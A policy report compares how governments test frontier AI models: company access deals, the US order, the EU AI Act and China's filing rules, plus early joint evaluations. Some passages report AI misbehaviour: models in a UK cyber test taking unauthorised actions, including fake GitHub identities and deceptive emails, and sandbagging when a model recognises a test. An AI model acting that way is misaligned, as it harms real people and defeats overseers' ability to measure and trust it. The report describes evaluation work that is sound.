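# Aligning Voluntary Frontier AI Security Partnerships Across Governments

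## What would it mean to align frontier AI security partnerships?

A frontier AI security partnership is an agreement under which a company that builds one of the world's most capable AI models lets a government examine the model without being legally required to. The best documented partnerships involve the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Each body negotiates separate terms with each company. Aligning the partnerships would mean making those terms compatible, so that governments can give some weight to tests run in other countries and companies don't face different requirements in each country.

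The word "frontier" is relative. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (AGORA, 2024), which companies signed in May 2024, applies it to general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". A model therefore leaves the frontier as better ones arrive. Lawmakers have often preferred a proxy, the amount of computation used in training, because capabilities may become known only after training or even after release, as Belfield (2024) explains in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. The proxy works only while computing power remains the main source of progress, which Belfield states as an assumption. The US government has since moved towards measuring capabilities directly. The White House's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, reserves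 the label "covered frontier model" for models that pass a classified threshold of cyber capability.

### What governments test, and what companies hand over

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it tends to behave, or how well its safeguards hold. Government evaluators concentrate on three dangers. One is that a model could give real help to a terrorist group or other non-state actor trying to make chemical or biological weapons. Another is loss of control: a model that gets round its safeguards, deceives its overseers, or copies itself without permission. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU named both in a 2024 statement, which appears in the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The remaining danger is cyberattack, and it has come to dominate. CSIS, in *Toward a Federal Framework*, traces the US government's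 renewed concern to April 2026, when Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model able to find thousands of software vulnerabilities across major operating systems by itself. (CSIS, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, is a Washington think tank.)

Testing for such things from the outside does not work well. If a model declines a question about pathogens, an evaluator who sees only the refusal cannot tell whether the model lacks the knowledge or its safeguards are blocking the answer. Evaluators also need time for elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools and repeated attempts that bring out a model's full ability. They therefore ask for more access than customers get, including access before release, called pre-deployment access.

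CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, reported in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that developers frequently supply models with safeguards reduced or removed, and that the agreements allow for testing in classified settings. The companies have been more specific. In OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the company listed what it gave the British institute for tests of its protections against biological misuse:

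- prototypes of safeguards that it had not made public
- "helpful-only" versions of its models, with certain guardrails taken out
- its internal policy guidance on biological misuse
- the written reasoning of the monitoring models that watch for abuse

It also switched off its system for banning suspicious accounts so that the testers could continue. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) lists similar kinds of access. Both governments received models ranging from unprotected to fully protected, live scores from the filters that screen for harmful content, and internal results, including weaknesses Anthropic had already documented.

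Companies agree to these partnerships partly for the expertise. Microsoft, in *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* (2026), argued that testing for national security risks depends on knowledge that only such institutes and their partner agencies hold. Companies also get free, highly skilled help finding flaws. UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports in 2025. Governments get an early view of new models. By May 2026 CAISI had completed over 40 evaluations, some of them on models the public had not yet seen. Most of the detail here comes from companies that have an incentive to present the arrangement as a success, but UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms the main point, that the institute had received non-public tools and details of safeguards from both firms.

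### From Bletchley to the security institutes

The partnerships date from the November 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England. Leaders of ten countries and the EU met the heads of the main AI companies and agreed that frontier models need testing both before and after release. The chair's statement, the UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023), left it to each government to ensure that models developed on its territory underwent outside evaluation. Alignment was part of the idea from the start, since the statement also recorded plans to share results with countries where a model would be in use, and to work towards shared methods and, "in due course", shared standards. Britain launched the first AI Safety Institute at the summit, and the United States founded its own.

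At Bletchley, four developers had promised pre-deployment access, but three of them had yet to provide it by late April 2024, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. The British and American institutes had meanwhile signed a memorandum with each other, and in August the American institute reached its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. NIST announced that the American institute planned to give both companies feedback in close collaboration with the British one. In November 2024 the institutes formed an international network. The AI Security Institute lists its ten members as Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US.

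In 2025, the British institute replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name, and the American one became CAISI. CSIS reads both changes as part of a wider retreat from safety as a political theme. The network also changed its name that December, becoming the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network, from here on). The UK Government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations* names Britain as its coordinator.

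Testing expanded in May 2026, when CAISI added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to its partners and disclosed that it had renegotiated its older agreements. The June executive order then called for a voluntary federal framework. The White House finalised it in August but had still not published it a month later, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported. At least one partner now doubts that voluntary testing is enough. In *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026), Microsoft called for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release.

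### A ladder of alignment

Officials who promise to "align" their testing may mean anything from a regular phone call to a common rulebook. It helps to divide this range into six steps, ordered roughly by how much of its own judgement a government gives up.

1. Governments exchange information about models and their risks. The American and British institutes undertook to do this in their 2024 memorandum, which the US Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety* describes.
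2. Governments share methods, so that their evaluators work in comparable ways. The Network completed its first guide to best practice in 2026, around a meeting in Seoul, the AI Security Institute (2026) reported.
3. Governments test jointly, with their evaluators working on the same model to an agreed plan. The same US–UK memorandum foresaw at least one such exercise, on a publicly accessible model.
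4. Governments accept each other's evidence, and use a foreign result without repeating the test. Microsoft proposes this for credible assessments "where requirements and methods are equivalent".
5. Governments accept each other's verdicts, and treat a foreign conclusion as settling the matter. In a hypothetical case, a CAISI finding that a model's safeguards are adequate would end the inquiry in Tokyo as well.
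6. Governments apply common thresholds, so that the same measured capability triggers the same response everywhere. In Seoul in 2024, 27 countries and the EU set out to develop shared thresholds for severe risk, according to the UK Government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.

Mutual recognition, a term from trade in ordinary goods, begins at rung 4. The step from there to rung 5 is bigger than it looks. Suppose UK AISI finds that a model breaks into a simulated company network in six attempts out of ten. CAISI could accept that number and still disagree about whether the model is fit for release, because it is responsible for different infrastructure and a different public. A verdict on release combines the measurement with a judgment about how much risk is tolerable, and governments do not usually let foreigners make that judgment for them.

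Governments also have not taken these steps in order. They declared support for common thresholds in 2024, when joint testing had barely begun. Agreeing on specifics has been harder. Two years later, CSIS found that the EU and US states still disagreed about which models to cover, which risks to count and how to define a catastrophe.

### Three harms of fragmentation

The usual complaint about unaligned regimes is duplicated testing. Some illustrative arithmetic shows how it could grow. Take six developers, within Belfield's range of five to ten companies that matter at the frontier, and ten governments, the size of the Network:

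- Separate dealings: 6 developers × 10 governments = 60 arrangements.
- Separate tests, if each developer releases one new model: 6 models × 10 governments = 60 evaluations.
- Full recognition: 6 models × 1 evaluation each = 6 evaluations.

Recognising each other's tests reduces governments' testing more than their paperwork. Ten governments that did this pair by pair would need 45 agreements (10 × 9 ÷ 2), so the paperwork shrinks only if they all join a single agreement.

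Sixty is also an upper limit, because it assumes that every government wants to test everything. Microsoft announced agreements with both countries on the same day in May 2026, but the two programmes overlapped only in part. The American one centres on methods for attacking models to expose failures, while the British one covers high-risk capabilities, safeguards, and how chatbots treat people in sensitive situations. There are signs of overlap elsewhere, as OpenAI gave the same cyber model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, to both bodies. So far, duplication seems to be more a risk than a heavy burden. But deep testing takes up engineers' time, and few companies could do it with ten governments at once. OpenAI's staff met UK AISI roughly weekly through the summer of 2025 and built special configurations for it, and Anthropic was in daily contact with its testers at critical phases.

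Gaps in testing do more damage and attract less attention, since people rarely complain about a test that wasn't run. If each government tests only the models built on its own territory, a model goes untested when its developer is in a country without an institute or declines to sign an agreement. If that model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run its trained parameters, it can't be recalled when a problem is found later. Gaps also appear when governments list different risks. The EU's code of practice for these models includes large-scale manipulation, for instance, but none of the American state bills that CSIS compared do. Accepting another government's test results can make gaps worse, because if nine governments rely on a tenth, whatever the tenth leaves out goes untested in all of them.

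Contradictory demands are the rarest of the three harms, at least if the phrase means that obeying one government makes a company breach its duties to another. Differing deadlines for reporting an incident are a nuisance, but a company can satisfy them all by meeting the earliest. Restrictions on access, however, can force such a breach. On 12 June 2026 the US government issued an export control directive that temporarily blocked non-US citizens from using Mythos and a sister model, Fable. A developer under such an order could not keep a promise to give a foreign institute's staff access unless the order made an exception for them.

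Cybersecurity regulation offers a rough parallel. Microsoft's *Why international alignment of cybersecurity regulations needs to be a priority* reports that more than 50 corporate security chiefs signed a letter warning that diverging national rules slow the response to attacks and limit the sharing of threat intelligence. The letter is testimony rather than measurement, and its signatories bear the cost of compliance, but they are also best placed to notice these problems.

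### The case for some diversity

None of this makes a single world evaluator desirable, because separate evaluators can catch flaws that others miss. Suppose each of two evaluators misses a given flaw one time in five. If their errors are unrelated, both miss it only one time in twenty-five (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04). If they run the same tests and miss the same flaws, the second evaluator adds nothing, and both miss it one time in five.

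Evaluators sometimes get things wrong at first. In July 2025 CAISI examined ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on a user's behalf, and found two security flaws. It initially thought attackers couldn't use them because other protections stood in the way. CAISI later found a way past those protections, and OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day of hearing about it. A government that had accepted the first assessment as final would have adopted the error, and might never have heard of the correction.

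OpenAI's account of that year also shows the two institutes finding quite different weaknesses, but CAISI was examining the security of the agent, while UK AISI was mainly examining the safeguards against biological misuse. The findings support dividing the work, but they are weak evidence for diversity because they don't show one tester catching what another overlooked. The ministers in Seoul gave a separate reason for variety, namely that test methods need to take account of the world's different languages and cultures.

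Even sharing methods, which looks like the most harmless form of alignment, has a drawback, because a second opinion is worth less the more closely evaluators copy each other. Governments can avoid much of this problem by agreeing on how to record and report results while leaving each team free to choose how it attacks the model.

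## How do national testing arrangements differ?

Before one government can use another's test results, it has to know what kind of programme produced them. The four most important programmes differ considerably. American and British officials test models that companies choose to provide. The EU legally requires developers to test their own models, then checks their work. China requires an assessment before a chatbot or similar service opens to the public, but this covers mainly the service's output and, to a much lesser extent, whether the model could help somebody attack a power grid.

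| | United States (federal) | United Kingdom | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those above a classified cyber threshold; reportedly not open-weight ones | Those a developer agrees to share | General-purpose models; the testing duty starts at 10^25 training operations or by designation | Generative services open to the public that can sway opinion |
| Who tests | NSA and other agencies; CAISI for unclassified work | UK AISI | The developer, usually with outside evaluators; the Commission may also test | The provider or a firm it hires; regulators check |
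| When | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | Before and after release, as agreed | Before release and throughout the model's life | Before public launch |
| May a company refuse? | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Who sees results | Government and developer | Government and developer; some publication | The Commission; sometimes a public summary | Regulators |
| After a bad result | No set consequence, but other powers exist | Advice and fixes | Orders to fix, restrict or withdraw; fines | No lawful launch; later, suspension |

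### The American order of June 2026

Executive Order 14409 gives the leading role to the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service. In section 3, the White House gave the NSA, the Treasury and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to develop a classified benchmarking process to measure how good AI models are at cyber operations, and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify, after consulting the National Cyber Director, CISA and others. NIST has a consulting role through the Commerce Department, and the order doesn't mention CAISI.

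The other product was a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development counts as covered. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners.

Under the order, the 30 days end when the developer gives the model to trusted partners, not at public release, as press accounts often describe. Suppose a developer plans to release a covered model to selected banks and utilities, as trusted partners, on 1 March and to the public on 1 April. The government's window would open no earlier than 30 January and close on 1 March. Thirty days is a maximum, so a company that offered three days would still be within the terms. The order leaves open whether a foreign testing institute could be a trusted partner.

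American officials use covered status to identify models that are good at hacking, partly so that defenders can use them. Section 2 directs CISA to help hospitals, community banks, local utilities and public authorities get access to cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. The benchmark is therefore a poor fit for a foreign government that mainly wants to know whether a model is safe to release.

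Under section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. A company may therefore refuse a review, but the clause limits only section 3 and leaves open what the government may do by other means. The export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable came ten days after the order. Forlini (2026) reports in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the controls effectively took both models off the market until the government and the company had strengthened their security. Forlini doesn't say whether a government test prompted the controls. Either way, developers now know that the government has compulsory powers as well as voluntary review.

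Ropes & Gray, an American law firm, also expects the scheme to become less voluntary in practice, because once most large developers take part, a company that stays out may face informal pressure and damage to its reputation. The firm adds that because the criteria are secret, developers cannot tell in advance whether a model will pass the threshold, and the public cannot comment on them as it normally would on a federal standard. The difficulty is greater for a developer outside the United States, which would be handing its best model to a foreign intelligence agency.

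### The framework nobody outside the room has read

Officials finished the framework by the 1 August deadline and briefed companies at the White House on 4 August. The guests included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft. According to Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, the companies in the room agreed to the arrangement, but the administration had no plan to publish it. A White House official confirmed to Reuters that the tests were final without saying how the government would report results or which metrics it would use, as Rozen (2026), in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, noted. What outsiders know comes from people who attended or heard about the briefing. Nolan collects these details:

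- The framework covers closed models that are "state-of-the-art" and pose a national security risk. A person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that officials had not clearly defined either term.
- Developers may submit a model for up to 30 days, in a version as close to launch as possible. Officials don't want early checkpoints, which are snapshots saved partway through training.
- Officials from several agencies carry out the review.
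- The government keeps the model in a high-security environment and logs who uses it. The developer's own employees may also face limits on using it during the review.

If the last detail is right, it would cover a company's private use of a model it hasn't released, which most testing schemes ignore. But the detail is second-hand, and "limited" could mean almost anything from recording log-ins to blocking access.

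The apparent exclusion of open-weight models spares American companies that publish their models' parameters a review, though some of them fear that customers will prefer closed models that the government has reviewed. It also leaves out the Chinese models that most worry the American government, those from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. This omission matters less than it may seem, because those companies were always unlikely to send an unreleased model to the NSA, and American testers can download the models after release.

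Critics on both sides of the regulation debate object to the secrecy. Adam Thierer of R Street, a think tank that favours light regulation, called the scheme a "de facto licensing regime". Representative Lori Trahan, who co-sponsors a bill to put oversight under civilian leadership, argued that a civilian agency should do the work in the open. The secrecy matters for alignment because a government can't accept a partner's results as equivalent to its own without knowing what the partner measured. An ally with access to American classified material might learn the criteria, but most members of the Network would not.

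The NSA's interest may already extend past the threshold. In late August, a top official said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). The agency's deputy director didn't say which companies were taking part.

### What remains of CAISI's role

CAISI has a new name. On 29 September 2026 the president ordered the executive branch to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", as the Commerce Department's *Super Intelligence* explains. The centre is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. (Its agreements with developers date from before the change, so the older abbreviation stays in use here.)

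NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* still officially describes CAISI as industry's main point of contact for testing. CAISI signs the voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of dangers to national security, including biological and chemical weapons, which the order's benchmark leaves out. The United States therefore has two voluntary programmes. The NSA leads one, based on a presidential order, that deals only with cyber capability, while CAISI leads a broader one based on its agreements with individual companies.

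CAISI's agreements with its five partners cover testing before and after release. Evaluators from other agencies can take part, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government specialists. NIST mentions only "voluntary product improvements" as a response to a bad result. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that officials expected the August framework to mirror evaluations already under way. If so, companies with a CAISI agreement may have noticed little change in the tests, even though a different agency now decides which models count.

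CAISI is also in a weak position to lead. Its director, Chris Fall, resigned after about three months, according to The Next Web's *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*. In November, the Associated Press reported that the centre still had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, 2026). The Associated Press also found that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office (PBS News, *AP sources*, 2026).

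CAISI seems to have stopped publishing its findings on frontier models in stages. In a letter of 26 June, the Republican senator Ted Budd asked the White House about press reports that CAISI had been ordered to stop. Budd (2026) argued that CAISI's published work on the Chinese company DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid insecure models. Yet NIST's website later listed a CAISI assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model that came out on 16 June, a week after the first of those reports. Either the order took effect slowly or it exempted Chinese models at first. In both cases, foreign governments lost the American source they could read most easily, and the NSA's results are no substitute for it.

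### Britain tests by consent

UK AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model. In an opinion article, *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) note that only legislation could change this and that the institute depends on developers' goodwill until then. No statute specifies which models it must examine either. It agrees with each developer which version it gets, how long it has access, which safeguards are switched off, and what it may publish afterwards.

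The institute gets access because it has something to offer developers. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before release and with attracting strong technical staff despite paying less than industry. If a developer ignores its findings, the institute can try to persuade the company or tell ministers, but it can't delay the release.

Voluntary testing has two weaknesses. The models an institute sees aren't a representative sample, because a developer that expects bad results, or has no use for the help, can decline to take part. And an institute that needs to be invited back has a reason to be lenient. The record on leniency is somewhat reassuring, because UK AISI has published an account that reflected badly on two developers and on itself. It disclosed that during its cybersecurity tests in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took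 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. Nolan reports that the models created false identities on the software-sharing site GitHub and sent deceptive emails to maintainers of real projects. The institute traced the 19 actions to a few connected behaviours, and said it had given the models internet access and turned off key safeguards.

The arrangement is more vulnerable to pressure from other governments than to its critics. In autumn 2026 the White House asked the leading developers to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had finished their reviews, and the institute did not regain full access for 17 days. A legal right to test might have helped, but a British law could hardly force an American company to defy its own government over a model not yet on sale in Britain.

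### The EU makes testing the developer's duty

The EU's AI Act is a binding law that sorts general-purpose models by the number of arithmetic operations used to train them. According to CSIS, basic duties on documentation and copyright begin at 10^23 operations, and the duty to test begins at 10^25. The European AI Office, the Commission's unit for such models, can also extend the testing duty to a smaller model that it considers risky enough. The Act calls models subject to this duty "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", and their developers have to notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that they will.

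CSIS cites the research group Epoch AI, which estimated that as of May 2026 about eighteen models had been trained with more than 10^25 operations, a European threshold. Only three of them (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) exceeded 10^26, the threshold common in American state laws. Anthropic's Mythos, which alarmed Washington more than any other model, wasn't on the list. Outsiders can only estimate training compute, so its absence may mean little. Still, compute is only a proxy for danger, and the American approach of measuring the capability itself is better here.

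Article 55 of the Act imposes four duties on the developer of a model above the threshold. The developer must evaluate the model, which includes attacking it to expose failures, and assess and reduce systemic risks. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and tampering. The Act calls for standardised evaluation methods that reflect the state of the art but doesn't specify them.

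Independent experts drafted the EU's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models with industry and others, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Signing is optional, but the AI Act's underlying duties are binding. Under Article 55, a developer may rely on the Code to show that it complies with the Act until the EU adopts formal technical standards. A developer that doesn't sign must show the Commission in some other way that it complies. Meta declined to sign in 2025, while OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed and xAI accepted only the safety and security chapter. "Voluntary" therefore means something different in Brussels than in Washington, where a company that turns down the NSA owes it nothing further.

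The Code is the most detailed public statement by any of the four of what makes an evaluation good enough. It sets standards along these lines:

- Results should be valid for the test itself, should hold outside the test setting, and should be reproducible.
- Elicitation should at least match what a realistic attacker could achieve, so that testers don't understate the danger.
- Testers should guard against a model that deliberately performs badly because it has recognised the test.
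- Independent outside evaluators should take part, unless the model resembles one already accepted as safe or the developer can't find anyone qualified.

The requirement for outside evaluation was the most disputed. Companies complained that it went beyond the EU's AI Act, which allows them to rely on internal evaluation alone. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chaired the Code of Practice's working group on technical risk mitigation, insisted that companies shouldn't "grade their own homework". The compromise gives developers some discretion, since they are the first to judge whether a new model resembles an old one. It may also help governments align their testing. If UK AISI has tested a model before release, the developer could plausibly submit that work as its outside evaluation, provided that the institute let it share the results with the EU.

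The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, and if those are not enough, or if its scientific advisers warn of a systemic risk, it can test the model itself or appoint experts to do so. Article 92 allows access to the model through a programming interface or to its source code. The Commission can then require the developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model, or withdraw it from the European market. It can also fine developers, including for refusing access for an evaluation, up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were already on sale before August 2025 into compliance.

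*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares several AI governance arrangements using the political scientist Mark Bovens's definition of accountability, under which an overseer must be able to observe an organisation's conduct, make it explain itself, and impose consequences. A developer that works with CAISI or UK AISI accepts observation for as long as it chooses, and often accepts having to explain itself, but the agreements contain no sign of consequences. The Commission has all three powers on paper, but they are only four months old, and it has far less practice at testing frontier models than UK AISI.

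### China checks public services before launch

China's rules are also binding, and they apply before launch. The main rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, issued with six other bodies in 2023. Article 2 limits the Measures to services offered to the public in mainland China. They do not cover a company that develops a model for research or uses it only internally, however capable the model is.

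Under Article 17, a provider whose service can shape public opinion or mobilise people has to carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the regulator. In practice, regulators treat a successful filing as the condition for opening a public chatbot. The provider can run the assessment itself or hire a firm. A 2024 technical document from the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260-003, sets out what to check. It is numerical to a degree that no Western scheme matches:

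- The provider builds a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 listed risks.
- Testers sample at least 1,000 of these, and at least 90 per cent of the answers have to be acceptable.
- On a separate set of questions that the model ought to decline, it has to decline at least 95 per cent.
- On a set of ordinary questions that it ought to answer, it may decline no more than 5 per cent.

China's filing tests examine how a model behaves with its safeguards on. The first group of risks on the list is content that violates "core socialist values", including calls to overthrow the state. Others concern discrimination, commercial wrongdoing and individual rights. A model could pass all of these tests and still be very good at hacking. UK AISI, by contrast, often tests with the safeguards off. British and American evaluators would therefore learn almost nothing from a Chinese filing about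 the dangers they study, and their reports would be of little use to a Chinese official deciding on a filing.

A provider that fails the filing process can't lawfully open its service to the public, and the Measures let authorities order corrections or suspend a service that is already running. Article 19 requires providers to cooperate with inspections and to explain their training data and algorithms.

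China's work on dangerous capabilities has been largely voluntary. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Huawei, signed safety commitments organised by an industry alliance. The commitments cover red-teaming, meaning deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave. Experts in China have called for more. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report for the Chinese-led World Internet Conference, recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment wherever the harm could be widespread and hard to reverse. It also recommends that developers set capability thresholds in advance and keep the ability to roll back or shut down a system.

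Contributors to that report include people from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei, MiniMax and the British Standards Institution, and it states that it does not represent any country. It is evidence of what Chinese experts and companies are willing to be associated with, but not of what the CAC will require. Still, its proposals for joint work are close to the lower levels of alignment. Qiao and colleagues call for safety evaluations that produce "comparable, interpretable and reviewable evidence", and most of the 24 countries they assess are weaker at evaluation and verification than at setting up institutions.

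### Smaller regimes, and the American states

Four other members of the Network fall between these models. South Korea is closest to the EU. Its AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers to manage the risks of systems above a compute threshold, which the government set at 10^26 operations. The government also promised a grace period of at least a year before issuing fines. Japan passed an AI law in 2025 that relies on guidance and cooperation and contains no penalties, and its safety institute develops test methods. Canada founded an institute in November 2024, but its proposed AI and Data Act lapsed in Parliament two months later. Singapore made a research centre at Nanyang Technological University its safety institute and has preferred voluntary testing tools. All four could fairly easily join an agreement on test methods, but an agreement to enforce one another's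 findings would have to exclude at least Japan, because its law has no penalties.

Fragmentation also occurs within countries. California's S.B. 53 and New York's RAISE Act bind large frontier developers whatever the federal government decides. Their main duties apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations by companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue. Both laws require developers to publish a safety framework and assess catastrophic risks. Developers must disclose whether they used outside evaluators but don't have to use them, and neither state sends government testers to examine a model before release.

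The two laws were further apart in draft. An earlier version of New York's bill covered distilled models, which are small models trained to imitate larger ones, and required outside evaluation. Legislators dropped both provisions, and the final text moved closer to California's. A large company can manage the remaining differences. Incident-reporting deadlines differ somewhat, and California protects whistleblowers, while New York's final text doesn't mention them. Illinois has since departed from both by requiring outside evaluation. CSIS attributes the general convergence to the same companies, academics and campaigners helping to draft most of these rules. This is encouraging for alignment between countries, though that may be harder to achieve, because the states share a language and a legal system and none of them runs an intelligence service.

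The sharper conflict is between the states and Washington. In December 2025 the president ordered a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the administration wants Congress to override them. Federal officials test models, but companies have no duty to cooperate. The states do impose duties on companies, but they don't test models. A foreign government looking for an American counterpart to the European regime would have to combine federal testing with state duties.

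### Procedure and purpose

Suppose an American company trains a closed model with 5 × 10^25 operations, and the model is very good at breaking into computer networks. The NSA and UK AISI examine it if the company offers it. The EU requires the company to test it for hacking, loss of control and large-scale manipulation. California's law doesn't cover it because its training used only half the compute needed to qualify. China's rules apply only if someone offers it to the public there.

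The American framework apparently does not cover a Chinese open-weight model of the same size and ability, although CAISI can download it on the day of release. UK AISI, which usually needs permission, can do the same without it. European duties apply if the developer puts the model on the EU market, since the Act's exemption for open-source models does not cover those with systemic risk. In China, the company has to pass the content assessment if it runs a public service on the model. No government outside China is guaranteed access to the model before release.

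Several of the differences in these examples are procedural, and officials could settle them without compromising their priorities. A developer could submit the same near-final version to each evaluator. Governments could schedule their reviews to overlap, so that a 30-day American review ran alongside a British one. The gap between compute and capability thresholds could also shrink, because the European AI Office can already designate a model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations, and a strong result on a cyber test would be a good reason to do so. The divide between voluntary and binding regimes matters less for sharing evidence than it may seem, because a measurement is equally informative whether or not the developer volunteered for it.

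Other differences come from what each government wants the tests for. The EU treats manipulation and violations of fundamental rights as dangers that developers must control, but the NSA's benchmark doesn't cover them. China's required assessment protects the state's control over public speech, an aim that democratic governments won't help with. A test's purpose can also require secrecy. The United States classifies its benchmark because an adversary could use the results to learn which models make good weapons and which American systems those models can break. Officials could write summaries for allies, but the allies would have to take them on trust.

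NIST assigns CAISI to represent American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", and to help secure American dominance of international standards. The European AI Office exists largely to enforce the kind of regulation that CAISI is assigned to oppose. Staff of the two bodies could still agree on how to run a cyber test, but CAISI would find it much harder to sign an agreement that made European enforcement easier, however good the test.

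## What have governments' joint tests achieved?

American and European officials have worked on the same cyber test before. In February 2025 the US institute and the European Commission both helped analyse the results after Britain tested a model on hacking tasks for the Network. This was the second of the Network's three published joint exercises.

| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
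|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders | US, UK, Singapore | Singapore, Japan, UK | Singapore, UK |
| Other named participants | None | Australia, Canada, EU, France, Kenya, South Korea, US | Australia, Canada, EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea |
| Main models tested | Llama-3.1 405B | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 (27B) | Unnamed; one closed, the rest open-weight |
| Subject | Maths, reading, 14 languages | Safeguards in ten languages; hacking | AI agents: data leaks, fraud, hacking |
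| US role | Co-led | Helped analyse the hacking results | None listed |

The exercises were practice, meant to show whether the institutes could run a test together and agree on the result. They were not meant to decide whether any model was fit for release. Britain and the United States had meanwhile tried more ambitious testing as a pair, on models the public couldn't yet use.

### The US–UK tests of 2024

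The first joint test covered an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released on 22 October 2024. US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* presents it as a joint evaluation, but each institute ran its own tests. (US AISI, the US AI Safety Institute, was CAISI's original name.) MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024) put "joint" in quotation marks for that reason. It also noted that the work covered biology, cyber operations, software and safeguards, but that the institutes published only the American results for biology. The American institute also built its own automated grader to test the model's safeguards, and an appendix to the technical report by US AISI and UK AISI (2024) describes that grader.

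The institutes then tested OpenAI's o1, this time on biology, cyber operations, and software and AI development. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) report that they ran their tests independently but worked together on methods and interpreting the findings. Both developers received the results before releasing their models.

Dividing the work made sense because the institutes had access to o1 for what NIST called a "limited period", and two teams can test more of a model's abilities by running different tests. But this approach can't show whether both teams would get the same result from the same test. If one institute finds a model good at hacking and the other finds it mediocre, they may just have set it different tasks.

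### Three teams and a school maths test

The Network's first exercise addressed that question. In October and November 2024, American, British and Singaporean testers ran the same public benchmarks on the same model, Meta's open-weight Llama-3.1 405B. (A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a fixed method of scoring the answers.) The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) acknowledged that the questions were probably too easy to separate good models from one another, but that didn't matter for comparing the testers.

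On GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems, the model scored 96.4 per cent in the American test, 94.8 in the British and 89.9 in the Singaporean, although all three teams had shown it eight worked examples and asked it to write out its reasoning. They swapped code, read the transcripts together and found that their software differed in how it picked the final answer from the model's text and in how much text it let the model write. Once they had fixed this, Singapore's score rose to 96.2. If Singapore had tested alone, it might well have published 89.9 per cent, and other governments would have had no obvious reason to doubt the figure.

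They also disagreed on SQuAD2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer. The model scored 82.7 for the Americans, 77.5 for Singapore and 73.3 for Britain, on a measure that penalises both wrong and incomplete answers. The gap came from differences in prompting, not from a mistake. The American team had spent longer refining its prompt and asked the model to reason step by step, while the other two gave it basic instructions. The Network suggested reporting the range of scores that different prompting strategies produce.

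Only the American team ran a third benchmark, which covered 14 languages. The model did best in English and much worse in Yoruba and Swahili, but the testers had used English examples of reasoning for every language. Members concluded that they needed native speakers and designed the next exercise around them.

### Ten languages and an unreliable grader

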